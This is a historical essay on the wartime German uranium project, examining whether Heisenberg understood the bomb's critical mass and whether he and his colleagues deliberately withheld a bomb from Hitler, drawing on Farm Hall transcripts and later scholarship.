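# Heisenberg, the German Uranium Project and the Claim of Moral Restraint

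## The German uranium project and why it stayed small

Germany began military research on nuclear fission in September 1939. The project, which its members called the Uranverein or "Uranium Club", ran until the spring of 1945 and produced neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Its best-known member was Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics and probably the leading theoretical physicist still in Germany. After the war, Heisenberg and some of his colleagues suggested that conscience partly explained the outcome. The writers Robert Jungk and Thomas Powers turned this suggestion into a story of deliberate refusal, here called the restraint claim. Others rejected it, beginning with Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the Allied search for a German bomb. The dispute has lasted some eighty years, and people now also draw on it when arguing about whether AI researchers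 can or should withhold their work.

### Two routes to a bomb

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes on average at least one more, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Natural uranium is poor material for a chain reaction. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, and only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which splits readily. One remedy is to add a moderator to natural uranium. This is a material such as heavy water or graphite that slows neutrons down, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. The result is a reactor, which gives off heat at a controllable rate. A bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235 and works with fast neutrons. It also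 needs a lump of uranium big enough that neutrons do not escape through the surface faster than fission replaces them. The smallest such amount is called the critical mass. Above it, the reaction grows so quickly that it releases an enormous amount of energy before the metal can fly apart.

Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, is very hard because the two forms of uranium behave alike chemically and differ in mass by little more than 1 percent. Any process that separates them has to repeat the same tiny gain many times.

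The other route to a bomb uses a reactor. While the reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, in two steps, into element 94, now called plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium without sorting isotopes. Anyone who built a reactor was therefore working on a route to a bomb, whatever his intentions.

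### From the discovery of fission to the end of 1941

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in Berlin in December 1938, and their exiled colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what it meant. By April 1939 several German scientists had written to government offices about possible military uses. Abraham Esau, head of physics at the Reich Research Council, a civilian funding body, called together a first group that month. When war began, Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, took the work from him and gave it to Kurt Diebner, one of its own physicists.

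Army Ordnance also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Its Dutch director, Peter Debye, left for the United States rather than accept German citizenship, and Diebner took his place. Erich Bagge, a young physicist, then proposed recruiting Heisenberg, his former doctoral supervisor.

Heisenberg worked out the theory of a reactor in reports of 6 December 1939 and 29 February 1940. He concluded that natural uranium would sustain a chain reaction with heavy water or very pure graphite, but that ordinary water would require enriched uranium. According to the historian Mark Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, Heisenberg added that nearly pure uranium-235 was the only way to make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than any known. The explosive took up half a page in 42 pages about reactors, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was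 the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*.

The plutonium route emerged the following summer. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close collaborator, reported that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element usable as an explosive. Walker thinks he meant plutonium from the start; Popp and colleagues say he first meant element 93, plutonium's short-lived forerunner, and corrected himself after reading an American paper. Either way, he soon drafted a patent application that described breeding element 94 in a reactor, extracting it chemically and using it in a bomb. By the summer of 1941 at the latest, members of the project had described both routes to a bomb in writing.

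The laboratory work went slowly. Robert Döpel in Leipzig and Karl Wirtz in Berlin built model reactors, too small to sustain a chain reaction, to measure how neutrons behaved in them. In Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth spent well over a year on an enrichment method that failed with uranium, then turned to centrifuges in 1941. Army Ordnance had chosen heavy water as the moderator, and a single plant in occupied Norway supplied it. Heisenberg estimated that a reactor needed about five tons. The plant at first produced 10 kilograms a month, so five tons would have taken about forty years. Harteck's improved process eventually raised output to 180 kilograms a month. The project also had no cyclotron, the particle accelerator that American chemists used to make their first traces of plutonium. Popp and colleagues call the army's neglect of cyclotrons one of the great riddles of the story.

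### The decision of 1942

Until the end of 1941 Germany seemed to be winning without new weapons, and Army Ordnance had not asked the physicists when they could deliver nuclear weapons. Then the advance into Russia stalled, and on 5 December Army Ordnance called in the directors of the participating institutes and asked when the weapons would be ready and whether they could affect the outcome of the war.

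Heisenberg had given part of an answer a week earlier, on 27 November, when he wrote that a first reactor would take five to ten tons each of heavy water and uranium metal, and that Germany could not expect to make heavy water on a large scale in 1942 without many more workers. He did not mention explosives, but Diebner and several colleagues discussed them in a survey of more than 130 pages that they completed for Army Ordnance's review in February 1942. They considered separating uranium-235 certainly possible in principle but technically very difficult. Plutonium was another route, but nobody could test it until a reactor ran, and the reactor still needed uranium metal and heavy water. They guessed that 10 to 100 kilograms would be enough for an explosion.

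Army Ordnance concluded that neither side would win this war with nuclear weapons, and during 1942 the project passed to the Reich Research Council. This put the physicists in personal as well as professional danger, because work that did not matter to the war no longer kept them from the front. Harteck and Weizsäcker received call-up orders, and Heisenberg and a colleague had to use their connections to reverse them. Walker (2024), in *Selling Uranium*, writes that the scientists then began to "sell" their research. They stressed how powerful nuclear weapons would be and how hard the Americans seemed to be working on them, but did not promise to deliver any.

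On 26 February Heisenberg told an audience of officials and industrialists that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable effect, though very hard to obtain, and that a reactor could produce another such explosive. On 4 June he spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and others including Field Marshal Erhard Milch of the air force. He reported that Döpel's latest model reactor in Leipzig, with some 150 litres of heavy water and 600 kilograms of uranium metal, had given out more neutrons than went in, and that a version three to six times as wide ought to run by itself. He was more guarded about explosives than in February, saying only that it did not seem out of the question that a reactor might one day lead to them, and that nuclear energy could suddenly become decisive if the war with America lasted several more years.

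The text of the lecture survives, but what followed is known only from later recollections. In a 1967 interview, Heisenberg said that Milch asked how soon the Americans might have a bomb and was told 1944, while the physicists privately thought that they themselves would need at least three or four years. Milch also asked how big a bomb would be, and Heisenberg reportedly compared it to a pineapple. In his 1969 memoirs, Speer recalled asking the physicists what they needed and receiving, some weeks later, a request for several hundred thousand marks and small quantities of steel, nickel and other scarce metals. Surprised by how little they wanted, he offered one or two million marks, but they apparently could not use more for the time being.

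Speer also recalled asking Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly remain under control or might continue without limit. Heisenberg gave no final answer, and Hitler, Speer wrote, was not pleased at the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. The story is odd because Heisenberg's first report of 1939 had wrongly assumed that a reactor would settle by itself at a steady temperature. Speer reported to Hitler only briefly, later in June. By his own account, he gave up on the bomb in the autumn at the physicists' suggestion, after asking again how long it would take and again being told three or four years. He continued to support the reactor.

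Officials made the decisions, first at Army Ordnance in the winter and then in Speer's ministry between June and the autumn, but they relied on estimates that only physicists could give them. This gives the restraint claim some plausibility, because a scientist who wanted to keep a bomb from Hitler could hardly have done better than to call it slow and expensive. But that description was accurate, and Popp and colleagues, working back from what the American plants consumed, find Heisenberg's view that Germany could not make a uranium bomb during the war "entirely correct". Speer was writing more than twenty-five years later, with a reputation of his own to repair, so his figures are best taken as an indication of how small the request was.

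### Heisenberg, Diebner and the reactor at Haigerloch

Once the army gave up control, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, the research organisation to which the Berlin institute belonged, replaced Diebner with Heisenberg. Diebner gathered some younger physicists at an army testing ground at Gottow and continued his work. The two groups now competed for the same uranium and heavy water.

Heisenberg kept to layers of large uranium plates, which the manufacturer found hard to cast. Diebner used the uranium he could get, hanging small cubes of it in heavy water, and his neutron counts were much better than any from Leipzig or Berlin. Karl-Heinz Höcker, the theorist who evaluated the experiments, told Heisenberg this in 1943, with little immediate effect. Sabotage and Allied bombing interrupted the supply of heavy water from Norway, and air raids made work in Berlin nearly impossible. Heisenberg's institute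 moved to Hechingen in the south-west and built its last reactor in the neighbouring village of Haigerloch. Wirtz had wanted to use uranium cylinders, but time ran out and he copied Diebner's cubes.

The Haigerloch reactor held 664 uranium cubes in about 1.4 tons of heavy water. In the spring of 1945 it came close to a self-sustaining reaction but did not reach it. Timothy Koeth (2019), in *The Physicists in the Basement of the High Castle*, attributes the failure to bad management, which left materials scattered among competing groups that should have pooled them. This plausibly explains why Germany had no working reactor, but it does much less to explain why it had no bomb. A reactor makes roughly three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and a bomb of the American type took about 6 kilograms. The first American heavy-water reactor held more than four times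 as much heavy water as Haigerloch and ran at 0.3 megawatts. At that power, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken over seventy years.

The historian Rainer Karlsch argues that Diebner's men tested a small nuclear device in the last months of the war. Walker accepted much of this in 2005 but allowed that the device may have produced no nuclear reactions. Popp and colleagues dismiss such bombs as impossible.

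### Why nobody enlarged it

The usual estimate of German spending on the project is 10 million marks, or 4 million dollars at the 1940 exchange rate. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bombs dropped on Japan, cost 2 billion dollars. At its height in 1942, the German project had about seventy scientists, about forty of whom spent more than half their time on it. The American workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. German industry made less than 14 tons of uranium metal during the war, while a single American pilot reactor held 100 tons.

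The German state could afford one enormous and uncertain weapons project, and it chose the V-2 rocket over the atomic bomb, so lack of money does not explain why the uranium project stayed so small. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks, a burden on the German economy that Popp and colleagues think was comparable to that of the Manhattan Project on the American economy.

Walker (2024), in the *Introduction* to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, explains the project's small scale by the timing of the war. In his account, nobody needed powerful new weapons while the fast campaigns were succeeding, so the research had low priority. When the war slowed down, the 1942 review showed that a bomb could not be ready in time to influence it. Work continued at a modest level because the Americans seemed to be doing the same. The physicist Cameron Reed (2025), in his review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, points out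 that the Allies reached their own turning point in the same months, from autumn 1941 to mid-1942, but built up their programme because they expected a long war in which a bomb might prove decisive.

Reed is also one of Popp's co-authors, and they dispute part of this account. Walker has written that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb "depends on the meaning of 'try'", since the state made no industrial effort but the scientists did what they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues deny that the scientists did what they could, and argue that Germany never began a bomb programme. In Birmingham in March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from Nazi rule, took only a few days to write a short memorandum showing how a uranium bomb would work, and the British effort grew out of it. No German physicist produced an equivalent and no official asked for one. Popp and colleagues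 read the technical part of the February 1942 survey as containing no work on how a bomb would function and no sign that the discovery of the plutonium route had changed anyone's plans.

Both sides agree that the German government never ordered an industrial effort, and this is the more important point for the claim of moral restraint. Popp and colleagues hold that a uranium bomb was out of reach throughout, and that a few plutonium bombs were barely conceivable, with very low odds, if an aggressive project had started by about mid-1940. Germany had just defeated France then and saw no use for such bombs.

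### Farm Hall

Much of the evidence about motive comes from conversations recorded at Farm Hall, a country house in Godmanchester, near Cambridge. British intelligence held ten German scientists there from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946, with microphones hidden in the walls. They were Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Wirtz, Diebner, Harteck and Hahn; Bagge and Horst Korsching, who had worked on enrichment; Walther Gerlach, who had administered the research from the end of 1943; and Max von Laue, who had taken no part in the uranium work. On 6 August they learned of Hiroshima and began to discuss why Germany had no such bomb.

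The British government released the Farm Hall transcripts in 1992. Ryan Dahn describes their limits in *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022). The eavesdroppers recorded on shellac discs that they resurfaced and reused, so nobody can now check the wording or hear the speakers' tone. They transcribed only what seemed important to them, chiefly technical knowledge about bombs, and summarised some of the rest. Only a few passages survive in German, and the rest exist only in English translation. The speakers were also prisoners with an obvious interest in how the world would judge them, and within two days they had agreed on a written statement about their war work. Laue later called the account behind it the *Lesart*, German for "reading" or "version".

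Even so, the transcripts include things that the statement left out. Walker reports in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that Heisenberg said the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to recommend that the government put 120,000 men on the job. In context, he sounds more unwilling to take responsibility for a gamble of that size than opposed to the weapon, though the original German is lost and the English translation is weak evidence of what he meant.

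The restraint claim runs together three propositions that need separate evidence:

1. German physicists could have advanced a bomb.
2. They chose not to, for moral reasons.
3. Their choice kept the bomb from Hitler.

The decision of 1942 is most relevant to whether any moral restraint by the physicists changed the outcome. Army Ordnance and then Speer decided against pursuing a bomb because it would come too late, and by 1942 they were right. If greater zeal from the physicists could have mattered at all, it would have been in 1940, when nobody was asking them for a bomb. The decision also shows that a lack of time and industrial capacity limited what they could have achieved, but it doesn't show how well they understood the weapon. It doesn't establish their motives either, because a physicist who was sincerely pessimistic would have given Speer the same advice as one who was quietly discouraging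 his government.

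## Whether Heisenberg knew how much uranium a bomb needed

Heisenberg gave the government discouraging advice in 1942, and whether he was holding anything back depends partly on how much uranium-235 he thought a bomb required. A rich country could at least consider the enormous task of separating a few tens of kilograms, but no country at the time, including the United States, could separate tons. If Heisenberg believed that a bomb took tons, he had little to withhold, at least about a uranium bomb. It is more plausible that he exaggerated the difficulty if he knew that tens of kilograms would be enough.

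People who knew Heisenberg remembered figures ranging from a few kilograms to several tons for the uranium a bomb needed, and he himself gave several different figures on the evening of 6 August 1945.

### The estimate Heisenberg gave Hahn

The internees at Farm Hall heard about Hiroshima around dinner time, and Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. In the transcript excerpts printed in Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), he says that the Americans might have ten tons of enriched uranium but could not have ten tons of pure uranium-235. Otto Hahn, who had thought that a bomb needed very little, asked whether 30 kilograms would not be enough. Heisenberg replied that it would not go off, because neutrons travelled too far between collisions. Hahn then asked why Heisenberg used to tell him 50 kilograms and now said two tons. (In the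 transcript Heisenberg says ten tons, so either Hahn misheard or something is missing.) Heisenberg answered that it might be 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms, and that they did not know even the order of magnitude.

Heisenberg stopped doubting the bomb after a BBC bulletin at nine o'clock. Later that night, alone with Hahn, he guessed that the Americans were separating about 30 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. Hahn asked whether they would need that much. Heisenberg thought they certainly would, but added that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235.

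Hahn asked how the bomb exploded, and Heisenberg estimated its size. He assumed that each fission in pure uranium-235 releases two new neutrons, so the number of neutrons doubles with every generation. Eighty doublings give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Splitting that many nuclei would produce an explosion equal to thousands of tons of TNT.

Heisenberg then asked how far the chain would spread in 80 generations. He took a neutron to travel about 6 centimetres between one fission and the next, each time in a random direction. In a random walk of this kind, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps:

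√80 × 6 cm ≈ 54 cm

Heisenberg concluded that the lump of uranium needed a radius of 54 centimetres, "and that would be about a ton". A sphere of that size, at 19 grams per cubic centimetre, actually weighs about 12.5 tons. Bernstein and Cassidy round this to 13 and point out that no Second World War bomber could have carried it.

Heisenberg's mistake in reasoning matters more than his mistake in arithmetic. He calculated the size of a sphere that would still contain the first neutron's descendants after 80 generations. A chain reaction requires only that fission replace neutrons at least as fast as they escape. If 100 neutrons cause 100 fissions and release 200 new neutrons, 90 of those can escape and the reaction will still grow, because 110 remain to cause the next round. The number of generations completed before the metal flies apart affects the power of the explosion, but not the critical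 mass.

Thomas Powers has called the random walk a shorthand way of estimating the critical mass. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who edited the Farm Hall transcripts, replied in The New York Review of Books in February 2001 that it was simply wrong because it left out the production of new neutrons. The method also gives a worse estimate when the data are better. The true distance between fissions is closer to 17 centimetres than to 6, and with that value Heisenberg's calculation would have given about 280 tons.

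### The lecture of 14 August

Eight days later, Heisenberg gave the other internees a lecture on the bomb and used a different method. It starts from an equation for the density of neutrons, N, at each point in the uranium:

∂N/∂t = D∇²N + N(ν − 1)/τ

The first term on the right describes neutrons spreading out from where they are crowded, and eventually escaping through the surface. D measures how quickly they spread. The second term describes the neutrons that fission adds, where ν is the number released by each fission and τ is the average time before a neutron causes the next one. In a small sphere escape wins and the density dies away, while in a large one production wins and the density grows exponentially. The critical radius lies where the two balance. For a sphere inside a thick reflector, a shell of heavy material that sends some of the escaping neutrons back, it is

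R = (π/2) × l, where l = √(Dτ/(ν − 1))

The length l, called the diffusion length, depends on how far neutrons travel between collisions and how many of them each fission releases.

To calculate a mass from the formula, Heisenberg needed to know how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. No German had measured this, because none had any pure uranium-235. He tried a range of values and got spheres with radii from 6.2 to 13.7 centimetres. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) converts these radii to masses of 19 and 205 kilograms. Heisenberg gave 16 kilograms for the smaller sphere, apparently because he used a lower density.

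The modern value is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and about 15 with a good reflector, so the lower end of Heisenberg's range was close. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls estimated about 600 grams, which was too low by a factor of nearly a hundred, because they assumed that fast neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily than they actually do. Their estimate was still enough to set the British to work. Heisenberg, too, would have needed only a rough figure in kilograms.

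### Evidence that he had a smaller figure during the war

The earliest evidence, and the only evidence written during the war, is the survey that Diebner and his colleagues completed for Army Ordnance in February 1942, which estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms. Mark Walker attributes the estimate to Heisenberg, and Meyer and Schwarz agree, but the report is anonymous and includes no calculation showing where the number came from.

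Scholars also disagree about which material the number referred to. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose, author of *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), insisted in The New York Review of Books in May 2002 that it was explicitly for plutonium. Logan (1999), in *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, calls it a parenthetical speculation about plutonium and accuses Walker of building his case on it. Landsman (2002), in *Getting even with Heisenberg*, a review of Rose's book, thinks Rose is probably right but finds the passage too ambiguous to be sure.

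Even if the estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms did refer to plutonium, it helps Rose less than he supposed. As Landsman points out, plutonium's critical mass is about a third of uranium-235's, a far smaller difference than that between kilograms and tons. The Germans had neither material to measure, and someone who guessed 10 to 100 kilograms for plutonium had no obvious reason to think that a uranium-235 bomb needed a hundred times as much.

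Hahn's memory that Heisenberg had once told him 50 kilograms is nearly as good as evidence. Hahn brought it up unprompted, within hours of the first news from Hiroshima and before Heisenberg had worked out the right answer, and Heisenberg did not deny it. But Hahn did not say when the earlier conversation took place or how Heisenberg had arrived at the figure.

Heisenberg is supposed to have told Field Marshal Milch in June 1942 that a bomb would be about the size of a pineapple. A ball of uranium that size weighs some tens of kilograms, which would fit well with his knowing the correct amount. But the earliest source for the remark is a letter Heisenberg wrote to Samuel Goudsmit in October 1948, which Powers quotes in The New York Review of Books. By then Heisenberg knew the correct answer, and he was arguing with Goudsmit about whether the Germans had understood the bomb. Erich Bagge, who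 was also at the meeting, later remembered Heisenberg shaping something like a football with his hands. This is some support, though Bagge was a former student speaking decades later. Bernstein adds that it is unclear what Heisenberg meant by the size of the bomb. One kilogram of uranium, about the size of a ping-pong ball, would destroy a city if all of it split, but only about 2 percent splits in a real bomb. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg did not seem clear about the difference between the amount that splits and the amount a bomb needs.

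The weakest testimony comes from Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with a private laboratory in Berlin. In his memoirs he recalled asking both Hahn and Heisenberg how much uranium-235 would set off an explosive chain reaction, and being told a few kilograms. He dated these conversations to 1940, but a list of dates in the same book places the visits in November and December 1941. Powers saw the signatures in Ardenne's guest book, which confirm the visits but not what the men said. In Powers's account, Hahn gave Ardenne the figure, with Heisenberg as his source.

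Together, this evidence makes it likely that a figure in kilograms was circulating in the project by early 1942 and that Heisenberg had mentioned one, but it doesn't show that he had calculated it.

### Rose's argument and the "reactor bomb"

Rose argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books in October 2000 that Heisenberg did the random-walk calculation in early 1940, concluded that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, and for that reason never pushed the project at full speed. On this account, the physicists' moral scruples do not explain the lack of a full effort.

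The best testimony for an early error comes from Charles Frank, a British physicist who advised wartime scientific intelligence. Frank remembered that Heisenberg opened the Farm Hall lecture with the crude calculation and presented it as the way the Germans had worked it out before. He thought Heisenberg had also said that he gave the same estimate at a conference in 1940. Frank had the impression that the better calculation was new to Heisenberg as well as to the audience. But his recollection, printed in 1988, is wrong on points that can be checked. He placed the lecture on the day after Hiroshima, and he remembered the improved answer as one or a few kilograms. His account also conflicts with Heisenberg's remark to Hahn that he had never worked the problem out.

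Rose tried to connect the error to a wartime document, Heisenberg's reactor report of December 1939, and here Meyer and Schwarz have the better of the argument. In the report, Heisenberg imagined a sphere of uranium with a source of neutrons at its centre, and compared the number of neutrons leaving the surface with the number that the source put in. With a reflector, the ratio is

neutrons out / neutrons in = 1/cos(R/l)

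As the radius R approaches (π/2) × l, the cosine goes to zero and the ratio grows without limit, so the reactor no longer needs the source. This is the same critical radius as in the 1945 lecture. Rose mistook the neutrons from the source for neutrons produced by fission, and concluded that Heisenberg thought an explosion needed a huge surplus of them and therefore a huge sphere. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, also holds that participants in the controversy have misunderstood the 1939 report, and notes that it gives the critical radius for a reactor with a reflector.

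So Heisenberg had the right concept from the start. To apply it to a bomb, he needed only to put in values for fast neutrons and pure uranium-235. Meyer and Schwarz do this with rough numbers that they think he had at the time and get a radius of 3.1 centimetres, or 2.3 kilograms, which is too low, as Frisch and Peierls's figure was. The general theory was not secret either. Peierls had published an analysis of critical conditions in late 1939, and *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, by Reed, describes it as the first detailed one. But Meyer and Schwarz admit that they have no hard evidence that Heisenberg ever did the calculation for a bomb.

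Rose's other argument concerns the "reactor bomb", a reactor that would run out of control and explode, built with highly enriched uranium and a moderator. Paul Müller, a young theorist in the Berlin group, described one in a report of May 1940. He wanted at least 70 percent more atoms of uranium-235 than of uranium-238, with water to slow the neutrons. According to Rose, the 1942 survey explained the idea at length and Heisenberg's team took out a secret patent on it. Logan describes the device in the survey as weighing many tons.

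The reactor bomb would not have worked, because slow neutrons take so long to produce each new generation that the uranium would heat up and blow itself apart after only a small part of it had split. Heisenberg explained this to Hahn on 6 August 1945, but it is harder to say what he thought in 1940. Meyer and Schwarz reply that he cannot have believed in the reactor bomb, because he had written in 1939 that only almost pure uranium-235 would explode, and in almost pure uranium-235 the neutrons stay fast. But his reason was that even a little uranium-238 would capture neutrons at a "resonance", an energy at which it absorbs them especially strongly. Neutrons have to lose most of their speed before they reach that energy, so he may still have been picturing slow ones, which weakens the argument. Meyer and Schwarz also suggest that Heisenberg let Müller continue in order to justify funding and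 keep him out of the army, but they offer no evidence. Müller was called up anyway and was dead by the spring of 1942.

The reactor bomb is good evidence that people close to Heisenberg were confused about weapons in 1940. There was similar confusion in Britain, where Landsman notes that James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, considered similar devices. But the reactor bomb doesn't establish that Heisenberg believed in a critical mass of tons throughout the war, and Hahn's figure of 50 kilograms and the 1942 survey both count against that. Rose's account also leaves the plutonium route open. If the survey's figure was for plutonium, as he insisted, the project was telling the army that one kind of bomb needed no more than 100 kilograms of explosive. Rose therefore had to argue that Heisenberg made a separate mistake and overestimated how long it would take to make plutonium.

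### Concealment, ignorance or neglect

Powers argues that Heisenberg knew how much uranium a bomb needed and hid it. In his reply to Rose in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Heisenberg had spoken of kilograms in 1940 and 1942 but later told officials who wanted a bomb that it would take tons. Powers cited no document for the statement about tons, and his own evidence weakens his argument. If the 1942 estimate came from Heisenberg and the pineapple story is true, then Heisenberg gave the small figure to Army Ordnance and to a field marshal, the people he would most have needed to deceive. He also had no obvious reason to keep up the pretence in private with Hahn after the war in Europe was over.

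Meyer and Schwarz think Heisenberg hid what he knew in case the British were listening, and instead gave the guess of several tons that had been common before the war. In their view, he believed the Germans were ahead in reactor research and hoped to trade this knowledge for concessions from the Allies. Others, including Bernstein, have also thought Heisenberg saw the reactor work as a bargaining chip. But a month before he gave that estimate, when Diebner asked whether there were microphones at Farm Hall, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for real Gestapo methods. His wife later wrote that he had meant this as a joke at the expense of anyone who might be listening, but her source was Heisenberg himself. Frank, who studied the transcripts, found no attempt by the internees to feed the British information.

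The theory also covers only the remarks before nine o'clock. Heisenberg knew that the bomb was real by the time he gave his calculation later that night, and Meyer and Schwarz propose that he was simplifying it for Hahn, a chemist. But Hahn had just asked whether a bomb needed as much as 30 kilograms, so an answer of "about a ton" would have misled him. A simpler explanation is that Heisenberg did not have the answer ready.

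Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, suggests that Heisenberg had forgotten the amount. Gottstein worked under Heisenberg for twenty years after the war and is sympathetic to him, but the suggestion is reasonable. Heisenberg had been busy with reactors, cosmic rays and philosophy for three years, and he could easily have forgotten a number he had only ever estimated. Meyer thought it impossible that a physicist would forget the order of magnitude of such an important number. That objection would be strong if Heisenberg had derived the number, but it is much weaker if he had guessed it.

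Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, drew a different conclusion from the same mistake. In *The German Uranium Project* (2000), he argued that Heisenberg could not have been working on a bomb during the war, because he did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945. This is persuasive up to a point, since anyone designing a bomb would have had to settle the question early. Manfred Popp took a harsher view in 2016, arguing that the Germans did not know how to build a bomb at all. The project's record largely supports him. According to Landsman, the Germans knew the basic principles, but they had not measured the behavior of fast neutrons in uranium-235 or plutonium, had not isolated either material, and had not considered how to bring the pieces together so that they would explode. Landsman adds that they were doing a feasibility study, and most of the work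 they proposed in 1942 never took place.

Bernstein's view fits the evidence best. In *Heisenberg and the critical mass* (2002), he found it remarkable that Heisenberg, having worked out the reactor theory, never asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. He later told Meyer and Schwarz that Heisenberg could have calculated the critical mass but didn't. This would explain why the wartime estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms was so loose, why Heisenberg gave Hahn such different answers in one evening, and why he needed only eight days to get it right once he tried. Hahn's figure of 50 kilograms puzzled Bernstein, who wondered why Heisenberg would get the calculation wrong after once doing it correctly. But nothing shows that Heisenberg had done the calculation before, and a range as wide as 10 to 100 kilograms could easily be an informed guess.

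Meyer and Schwarz see a trace of earlier work in the lecture itself, where Heisenberg used a numerical shortcut without explaining where it came from. He is at least as likely to have worked it out in the preceding week. Its constant was also too large for the values he gave in the same lecture, which would be surprising in a formula he had been using for years.

If this is right, Heisenberg was not hiding a number from the German army, which had had a usable estimate since February 1942. But he never gave the army a calculation like that of Frisch and Peierls, which might have made the estimate convincing. He gave Hahn a technical reason for not doing one: he did not believe that anyone could produce pure uranium-235. According to Gottstein, Bethe wondered whether Heisenberg had simply not wanted to know.

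## Whether the scientists chose to withhold a bomb

Heisenberg's neglect of the critical mass calculation doesn't settle whether conscience held him back. He might have left it undone because he dreaded the answer, or because he thought nobody would ever need it. People often confuse three accounts of what he and his colleagues wanted.

### Heisenberg's version, Jungk's and Powers's

Heisenberg's own version is the most modest. In a 1947 article, which Landsman quotes, he wrote that the project could not have succeeded under German war conditions. He said the experts did not press for an industrial effort because they would have had to promise early results they knew they could not deliver. He later said repeatedly that he was glad events had spared him and his colleagues the moral decision. Rudolf Peierls, a former student of Heisenberg's, found this convincing. But he added in The New York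 Review of Books in April 1993 that it was "anybody's guess" whether the Germans would have worked on a bomb if they had thought it practical.

Robert Jungk, a journalist who had fled Nazi Germany, told a much more heroic story in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956). He wrote that the German physicists "obeyed the voice of conscience" and tried to prevent the bomb, while their colleagues in the democracies put all their energy into building one. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), gave the credit to Heisenberg alone, arguing that he hid what he knew from officials and colleagues and "killed" the project rather than just letting it lapse.

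Heisenberg was partly responsible for the confusion. Jungk had interviewed him, and in November 1956 Heisenberg wrote to thank him for a "fine and interesting book" and sent corrections as minor as the name of a novelist he had read at Farm Hall (*Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*). He did not want anyone to think that he had been in the resistance, and said he felt ashamed before the men who had tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. But he did not dispute Jungk's central claim, and Peierls notes that he never repudiated it in public.

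In a second letter, written in January 1957, Heisenberg did more than express relief. He wrote that because a bomb was possible but enormously difficult, the physicists had "a decisive amount of influence" over what happened next. They could truthfully tell officials that bombs would probably come too late for the war, or that an all-out effort might just produce them in time. If Heisenberg really saw the situation this way in 1941, he was not entirely spared a decision, since he could choose which of these two points to emphasise.

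Jungk withdrew his version late in life. According to Ryan Dahn in Physics Today, he admitted that his book was an example of "the temptation of wishful thinking in history". Christianity Today's *Mr. Uncertainty*, a 2000 essay by the physicist Karl Giberson, reports that Jungk also apologised for spreading a "myth of passive resistance" and said that his esteem for the physicists had blinded him. Jungk had witnessed none of the events, so his retraction doesn't prove the story false, but it does mean that the story depends on what Heisenberg and Weizsäcker told him.

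### The visit to Copenhagen

In September 1941 Heisenberg and Weizsäcker travelled to occupied Copenhagen for a conference at the German cultural institute, a propaganda body that Danish physicists boycotted. Heisenberg also visited his old mentor, Niels Bohr, and they spoke privately about nuclear weapons.

In his second letter to Jungk, Heisenberg recalled that the conversation took place on an evening walk and that he spoke only in hints, because he knew German agents were watching Bohr. He asked whether physicists should be working on uranium in wartime. Bohr asked whether fission could really produce weapons, and Heisenberg said that it could in principle, but only with a huge technical effort, which one could hope would not succeed during the war. Bohr was shocked and seemed to conclude that Germany had made great progress. Heisenberg then asked whether physicists everywhere might agree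 not to attempt atomic bombs, and Bohr thought it hopeless. Heisenberg conceded that the Americans had by far the better prospects, so his idea was indirectly, with some exaggeration, "a proposition in favor of Hitler".

Jungk printed only part of this letter in the 1957 Danish edition of his book, which Bohr read. Gottstein says that Jungk kept the praise but dropped the criticisms and Heisenberg's statement that he had not resisted Hitler. In American Repertory Theater's *What really happened in Copenhagen*, the historian Gerald Holton notes that significant parts were missing and that Heisenberg had warned that his memory might deceive him. Bohr was therefore responding to an incomplete account, but the full letter would hardly have satisfied him, because it still included a proposal he did not remember and left out the predictions of German victory he remembered hearing.

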